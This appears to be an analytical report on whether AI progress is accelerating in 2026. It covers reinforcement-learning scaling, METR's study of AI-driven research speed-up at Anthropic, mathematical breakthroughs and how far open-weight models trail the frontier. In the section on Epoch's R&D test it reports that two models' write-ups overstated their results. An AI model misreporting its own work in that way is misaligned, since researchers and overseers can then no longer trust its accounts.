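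Arithmetic shows why the increases get harder. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning, and every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same gain in capability. The first tenfold increase raises total compute from 101 to 110 units, or 9%, and the second raises it from 110 to 200, or 82%. The third raises it from 200 to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much. The first two gains together less than double the total, but the third has to wait until the company has far more compute.

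Companies seem to have quickly used up much of this room to scale reinforcement learning. In notes to its data, Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning at about 10% of pre-training compute for o3 in April 2025. For xAI's Grok 4, released that July, it gives a range of 10% to 100%, with the upper figure based on a slide from xAI's launch. These estimates are rough, but if the upper figure is right, at least one company had reached the point by mid-2025 where scaling reinforcement learning further required large increases in total compute, and the gains should have started to shrink soon afterwards.

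The best ECI score rose by only 3.2 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro that October, a rate of about 7 a year. A forecaster looking at those six months could reasonably have concluded that the burst was over, but the scores then caught up with the faster trend. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, helped by a further acceleration after October. The time horizon had also kept up with its faster trend in early 2026. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate and almost exactly on it at 80%.

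The latest record points further in the same direction. Epoch's September trend predicted a score of about 168 for a record-setting model released on 9 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the treatment of perfect scores affects the new index, so the exact figure may also depend on that choice. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so a method based on log-odds has to replace it with a slightly lower score, and the strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

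Even so, if progress had returned to the old rate after Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, the record would have been only about 165 by November, well below Fable 5.2's 174. Two years of scores therefore show no sign that the faster trend is fading. They don't refute the argument about the small base, because its supporters never had to say when the cheap increases would end, and companies could have kept up the pace by increasing their total budgets or finding other improvements. To settle the question, we would need to know how much the leading companies now spend on reinforcement learning, and they rarely publish those figures.

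## Whether the acceleration of 2026 will last

The faster trend that began around the arrival of reasoning models was still holding in November 2026, and progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up again. If a new method or a larger model caused this second speedup, the effect should eventually fade, as earlier waves did. But Anthropic's researchers now hand much of their work to AI, and if that made them faster, each better model could speed them up further. The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good, but the evidence about why is much weaker.

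### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of starting date

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a model family above its Opus line. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. The scores of its earlier models had followed a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above it. Anthropic measured the change by fitting a line with one bend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

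Both figures depend heavily on one model. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line rising at 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. By a rough calculation, how much the slope steepened depends on the starting date. If the extra 5.8 points built up over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, they add about 16 points a year to the slope and slightly more than double it. If they built up over the two months since Opus 4.6, they add about 35 points a year and make the slope 3.6 times as steep. That multiple would have been 2.4 if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump in level, the true multiple is 1, meaning the slope did not change.

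Nine days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored only 1 point above the old line, within the margin of error. Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation because it hadn't beaten the record. This is normal when tracking the frontier, but it means that an ordinary score can't lower the slope after an unusually high one has raised it. Opus 4.7 came from the lesser model family, so its score doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was a fluke, but it suggests that whatever had lifted Mythos Preview hadn't yet reached the rest of Anthropic's models.

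Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the advances it could identify without significant help from AI, but it did not disclose the details. The evidence in April therefore pointed to a jump equal to about five months of progress, with little reason to expect a new rate of progress.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Seven months is close to the model's five-month lead on the general index, so the hacking result may simply reflect a better model overall.

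### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

More models followed over the summer, which made it possible to check whether progress had really sped up. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, studying both that question and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

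*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The data covered unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

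METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2× | 1.3× to 3× would not surprise METR |
| AECI scores | 1.9× | 1.5× to 2.8× (95% interval) |
| AECI scores under other analysis choices | | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× | |

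METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could exaggerate its speed-up, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on more and more of the index's benchmarks, which makes recent scores less precise.

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. On that 80% estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up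 by November, and they have since brought their timelines forward.

Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The 80% is an informed guess by people who saw far more than the public has, so it deserves some weight, but nobody has measured AI's share directly.

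### A jump, a late arrival or a new trend

Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress, could explain the results from the public models alone. However, the unreleased models in METR's data kept improving too fast to fit that explanation. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

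But there could have been both a jump and a faster trend, as with reasoning models. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Among Opus models alone, scores rise by almost 35 points a year, faster than among the Mythos models. That can't continue for long, because the Opus models would overtake the Mythos ones. The faster rise may be a temporary catch-up, in which Anthropic uses the stronger Mythos models to train the Opus ones. dprkay also warns that the margins of error are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise.

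Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, that the speed-up may have nothing to do with AI doing research. On the public ECI, the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. So each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry doubling its rate twice. On this account, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

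If Anthropic was only catching up, the industry record should continue to rise at about 14 points a year, or somewhat faster because Anthropic's slope was already a little steeper than OpenAI's. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, Epoch's record rose at about 28 points a year. Some of that comes from Epoch's change of method, which added 3 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. If Fable 5.2 gained the same amount, the rate falls to about 20. That is still faster than 14, but a rate calculated from two scores is weak evidence. The next few records should show whether Anthropic has made the whole frontier advance faster.

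### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

She starts from the two sources of capability, training compute and better methods. AI research speeds up only the methods. Let x be the share of earlier progress that came from growth in training compute, and m the factor by which progress in methods has to speed up. For total progress to double while compute grows at its old rate,

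x + (1 − x) · m = 2, so m = 1 + 1/(1 − x).

The value of m is 3 if half of earlier progress came from compute, and 2.5 if a third did. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

Finding better methods also takes two inputs, researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that the two matter about equally:

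research speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute is unchanged, doubling research speed takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Hiring and growth in compute used to offset this. But faster progress uses up ideas faster, while the human workforce grows at about the same rate as before, so after several months of rapid progress AI must supply even more labour to sustain it. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is 10 times the labour.

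Cotra compares the tenfold speedup to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring more researchers wouldn't have the same effect, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, but this is weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of estimating such effects. Data on output support a lower minimum gain. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as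 the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

The tenfold figure is most sensitive to the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. In April, 130 Anthropic employees surveyed about Mythos Preview estimated, on average, that it made them about 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calculated that a true fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic thought that doubling progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what its staff reported. In Cotra's formula, that corresponds to a labour weight of 0.25 to 0.3 instead of 0.5. With the lower weight, a twelvefold gain in labour would make overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast. METR's range includes both 1.6 and 2, so its estimate doesn't show which weight is right.

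### Why a feedback loop would change the shape of a wave

In the simple model of a wave, researchers find a share, e, of the remaining gains in each half-year, and e rose only because more people joined in. Better image classifiers didn't make anyone better at designing them. If AI did the research, each gain would also make the AI a better researcher, so e would rise as the wave advanced. AI might also discover the next large innovation sooner, starting a new wave before the old one had levelled off.

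Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. The result depends on whether each gain speeds up research more than it makes the next gain harder. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of capability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast after allowing for harder problems. The next doublings take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, and even an endless series, including the first, would take only 36 months. If research instead runs at 0.8 times its previous speed after each doubling, the next two take 15 and almost 19 months, and the burst fades.

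There is no public measurement of that factor at Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

A shortage of compute for experiments could limit the acceleration. Anthropic says that promising ideas have to be tested at scale. If a project takes one week of human work and four weeks on a cluster, infinitely fast researchers would only shorten it from five weeks to four. Cotra's formula implies a weaker limit because it assumes extra labour can make up for scarce experiments. Companies can also buy more compute as they grow. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

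AI labour is expensive too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Three more doublings would bring that to about $56,000 a day, or $14 million per researcher over 250 working days. Prices for the same work may fall, but spending can't keep growing at the summer's pace for long.

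The room for easy increases in reinforcement learning compute may also be running out. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may now be too high to double again. If scores keep climbing quickly through 2027, it will be harder to attribute the acceleration to easy increases in this compute.

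### What AI does in real research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technologist and writer Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark gains carry over to research at all. He compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. Based on the ECI trend, the best models on 1 September would have a METR time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. OpenAI's internal data imply a horizon of about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9 minutes. Part of this gap comes from comparing different models, but when Naam uses the ECI score of each company's own model, the benchmark-based figure is still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

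A gap like that is compatible with fast progress, because a much shorter horizon can double just as quickly. Naam's other finding matters more here. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. However, staff may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hold down the measured growth. Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic. He criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable figures, and without them it's hard to tell whether his findings conflict with METR's.

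METR's own tests support part of his case. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon work with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

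Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to inferring faster progress from the amount of work that AI does. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan replies that many companies already have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, but people would still do the work between those tasks, which would limit the overall pace. His argument is stronger against Anthropic's figures than against METR's estimate, which is based on the scores of finished models rather than on how many tasks AI took over.

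Two studies from October tested research ability more directly, with very different results. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they knew about the method.

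*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well a model chooses experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. This kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, this is like having 2.3 times as much compute, which in Cotra's formula would alone make research about 1.5 times as fast.

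The two results are compatible. TasteVal gave the model a defined task and measured how efficiently it investigated, whereas Epoch asked for a new idea that would match a human discovery. The scores of 15% and 2% also came from models other than Opus 5.5. Together, the studies fit METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. AI that makes human researchers more efficient could sustain a faster trend for some time. For the loop to run without those researchers, AI would also have to do well on tasks like Epoch's.

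### The famous problems of late 2026

Mathematics seems to offer the clearest sign of a sudden change. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

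On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the fastest possible way to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (November 2026) that decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected it to reach 2.

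A sudden leap in mathematical ability could produce such a run of solved problems, but so could steady growth. The best mathematicians have tried for years to solve the famous open problems and failed. Easier problems have already been solved, so many of those that remain may lie within a fairly narrow range of difficulty. If so, a steadily improving AI system would solve almost none of them for a long time and then many in quick succession.

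Suppose the difficulties of 100 problems follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 index points, and AI solves each problem as soon as its ability matches the difficulty. At 14 points a year, ability rises by 3 points about every two and a half months. If ability starts three standard deviations below the average difficulty, AI would solve about 2, 14, 34, 34, 14 and 2 problems in successive periods of that length. The rate of solutions rises seventeenfold and then falls back to where it began, although ability grows at a constant rate.

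Some evidence favours this explanation. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 reached 97.6% in September, broadly consistent with steady growth, and the first of the famous problems were solved within weeks. Two companies also refuted the same hypothesis in the same month with different models, which is easier to explain if general ability had reached the necessary level than if one of them had a secret method. Publication dates exaggerate the clustering because companies choose when to publish. OpenAI released its faster method for multiplying matrices in October, a month before the proof that no faster method exists.

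A real jump in ability remains possible. The companies haven't said how many famous problems they tried and failed to solve, or how much more compute they used than in earlier attempts, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. If steady growth explains the recent solutions, they should become rarer once AI has worked through the problems in this range of difficulty, even if its ability continues to improve. If ability jumped, AI should start solving harder problems as well.

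Patel stresses how suddenly AI improved at mathematics. Models went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in October 2026, and he expects AI research to follow the same course. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI companies need these abilities less than mathematicians do, because they mainly want methods that make training more efficient, and experiments can show whether a method works.

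AI research is a good target for patient trial and error, but testing an idea takes far more compute than having a computer check a finished mathematical proof. An improvement that matters only at large scale may need a large training run to confirm it. AI could therefore get through a backlog of small, easily tested improvements very quickly and still have to wait for compute to find an advance as important as the Transformer.

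## What happens after a model is released

Progress can speed up through faster research inside a leading company, or after a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), because anyone with suitable hardware can then keep improving the model. If innovations lead to waves of fast gains, such a release should start one. So far, these releases have mostly produced many variants of the released models, and the follow-up work that clearly raised general capability came from developers who could afford substantial further training.

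### Why modifying a model is cheap

Pre-training is usually the expensive part, and people who download a model don't have to repeat it. They can fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. Fine-tuning every weight still takes a lot of memory, because the computer also has to store how each one should change. With common settings, it takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with about 14 gigabytes to run the same model.

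Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids most of that cost. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Correcting two matrices in each of the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model means training about 4.2 million numbers. The resulting adapter is a file of about 8 megabytes that people can share and swap in and out of the model.

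Quantization makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. In a typical version, a program divides the weights into small groups, records a scale for each group and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. Each weight then takes 4 bits instead of 16, so a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 6.5 gigabytes instead of 26 and can run on a laptop, usually with a small loss of quality.

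Distillation trains a student model on the output of a stronger teacher. In the strict version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal the information this requires. Outsiders therefore collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student to produce similar ones, which is what most people now mean by distillation.

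### LLaMA in the spring of 2023

Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. By 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran a quantized version on a MacBook.

On 13 March, a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, then under $100 fine-tuning LLaMA on them. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight graphics processors, or 24 processor-hours, whereas Meta had used about 82,000 processor-hours to train the original model. On 30 March, developers from several universities released Vicuna-13B. They had fine-tuned the larger LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that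 ChatGPT users had shared online, and reported a training cost of about $300.

Those costs were so low partly because Meta had paid for the pre-training and OpenAI's models had generated the answers. The improvement was also narrower than it seemed. A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning trains it to answer, which makes it far more useful in conversation without necessarily teaching it anything new.

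Vicuna's developers reported that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality as judged by GPT-4, but they called the test non-scientific. Epoch AI's ECI scores, about 94 for Vicuna and 100 for LLaMA-13B with overlapping margins of error, show no gain in general capability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) also found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT closed little or none of the gap with it on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well, even though human raters liked their answers.

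Other variants did better. Stability AI built Stable Beluga 2 on Meta's Llama 2-70B and released it within days of the original, in July 2023. It scored 116.8, compared with 113.6 for Llama 2-70B. The margins of error overlap here too, and Stable Beluga 2 was still about 9 points below GPT-4.

Variants have continued to multiply. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models in its *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026*. Over 113,000 derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from Google's and Meta's models combined. The 200 most popular models accounted for about half of all downloads, and roughly half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each. The total also includes adapters, quantized copies and abandoned experiments, so it is a much better measure of how easy models are to modify than of progress.

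If this activity were advancing the frontier, an open-weight model should occasionally set a record. None of the 23 record-setting models in Epoch's September 2026 figures had open weights, and all came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Outsiders can still contribute indirectly, because the leading companies read and copy open research.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its copies

DeepSeek got much more out of further training. It released V3 on 26 December 2024, with an ECI score of 133.1, and R1 twenty-five days later, with a score of 139.7. It made R1 without a new pre-training run, by training V3's base model further, mainly with reinforcement learning. The 6.6-point difference equals about a year of progress at the rate before reasoning models. It may understate the effect of the further training, because DeepSeek had used answers from an early R1 model to improve V3 before V3's release.

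R1 arrived 130 days after o1-preview and scored about 4 points higher, though their margins of error overlap. OpenAI's full o1, released in December 2024, still scored 3 points higher than R1. By late February 2025, Google and Anthropic also had reasoning models that scored at least as high as o1-preview. OpenAI had published neither its model's weights nor its full reasoning, so rivals had to work out much of the method themselves. Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that a breakthrough can spread quickly because proof that something is possible persuades other companies to put serious effort into reproducing it.

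This fits the wave view better than the LLaMA case does. Several groups improved on a new method in quick succession, and the gains appeared in a broad measure of capability. Public weights helped the results reach people who had much less compute, but they weren't needed to start the wave.

DeepSeek published R1's weights along with smaller models that it had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Ho compares four of them, all built on Qwen2.5. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. It came much closer to R1 on MATH, an easier test, with 83.9% against 97.3%. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, it scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. How close a small model appears to be to the original can therefore depend heavily on the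 benchmark.

### Gains that arrive after release

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed an earlier generation of such improvements. It covered better prompts, programs that let a model work in several steps, methods for choosing among many answers, fine-tuning on generated data, and tools such as web browsers. Most of the improvements raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

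Those figures apply to particular tasks, so multiplying them wouldn't give a model's total room for improvement. They also describe models from before companies routinely trained reasoning and tool use into their products. Today's models already have some of these gains at release, which may leave less for others to add.

For 2025 and 2026, the best public evidence comes from models that developers updated under the same name.

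| Model | First score | Updated score | Gain | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 137.1 | 4.0 | 88 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 142.0 | 2.3 | 128 days |
| Qwen3-235B | 139.6 | 144.8 | 5.1 | 88 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.2 | 155.2 | 5.9 | 111 days |

At the reasoning-era rate of 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about 4.3 points in 111 days, which is less than V4-Pro gained from its update. But these are successful examples, and not every update helps. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 4 points lower than the March version, and three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 were within 0.6 points of one another. The models' own developers made all of these updates, so the gains are weak evidence of what an outsider with one graphics card could achieve.

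### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models don't set records, so studies usually measure how long they take to reach a level that closed models have already passed. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compare scores on general indices, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimate the lag in hacking.

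| Source | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | ECI, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Mozilla | Time horizon, September 2026 | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | Hacking tests, mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Barry | Hacking index, October 2026 | 6–7 |

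The range is wide partly because the definitions differ. Epoch gets its four-month figure by counting an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better, which is a lenient test. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes almost seven months to gain that much. On the general index, an open model therefore takes closer to six or seven months to match a closed one, though the difference becomes hard to detect after four.

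Private benchmarks suggest an even longer lag. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch says open models tend to do worse than closed ones when the questions are private. Leading companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which none of these measures include.

The lag also changes from week to week. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka found that it matched a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A lag measured on the day of a strong open release will look unusually short, so averages are more informative.

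The lag between open models and the frontier shows no clear trend. Epoch's average rose from three months for 2023–2025 to four in early 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, one of the models AISI tested, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A burst of progress at the frontier leaves open models further behind in capability even if they copy each advance just as quickly. Four months of progress added about 2 points before reasoning models and almost 5 afterwards.

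Open models have nevertheless become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's products successful. Some people surely did use R1 for such work, but a model that trails the frontier can still become good enough that people will pay for it.

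### How much of the catching up comes from distillation

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and their American rivals accuse them of relying on distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies called distillation the core of the development strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a common practice worldwide (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

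The agencies' details don't show how much distillation helped. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the original R1 and could only have helped with later versions. The list also omits o1, the model R1 was competing with. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That is enough time to improve the final stages of training, but probably not to build the whole model.

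*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one early project, researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

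In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but estimates that the other two companies could have collected 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. He still doubts that distillation is crucial, because some teacher models' answers unexpectedly make a student model worse, and large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts.

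MiniMax had the most exchanges with Claude of the three companies, but its M3 model, released in June, scored 147.8 on the ECI, below DeepSeek's V4-Pro (149.2) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (151.0), both released in April. The comparison is crude, since the companies have different amounts of compute and probably trained on other models' answers too, but it is some evidence against using the number of copied answers to measure how much a company gained.

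Ho's estimate seems the most reasonable. He thinks distillation might let a company reach similar broad capability with several times less compute, though he stresses that the evidence is patchy. The leading companies have roughly ten times as much compute as many of their open-weight rivals, so distillation would make up for much of that gap but not all of it. A better test would come if American companies kept their strongest models private for long periods. If distillation is the main reason rivals catch up, they should then fall much further behind.

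### What a release-day test can miss

Tests of V3 on its release day would have measured that version accurately but missed what its weights made possible. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek released a model built from V3 that was about a year more advanced, by the old rate of progress. V3's base weights were public, so another company with the skill and compute could have attempted the same thing. A release-day score is therefore closer to a lower bound on what people can eventually do with a model, particularly if a new training method has just appeared.

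Testers can also miss abilities that a model already has. AISI says its results probably slightly understate the full capability of open models, because it didn't tune its set-up for each one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in late October 2026, researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. The model had been available since at least August. The researchers may have been the first to test it in this way, so their result doesn't mean it had improved in the meantime.

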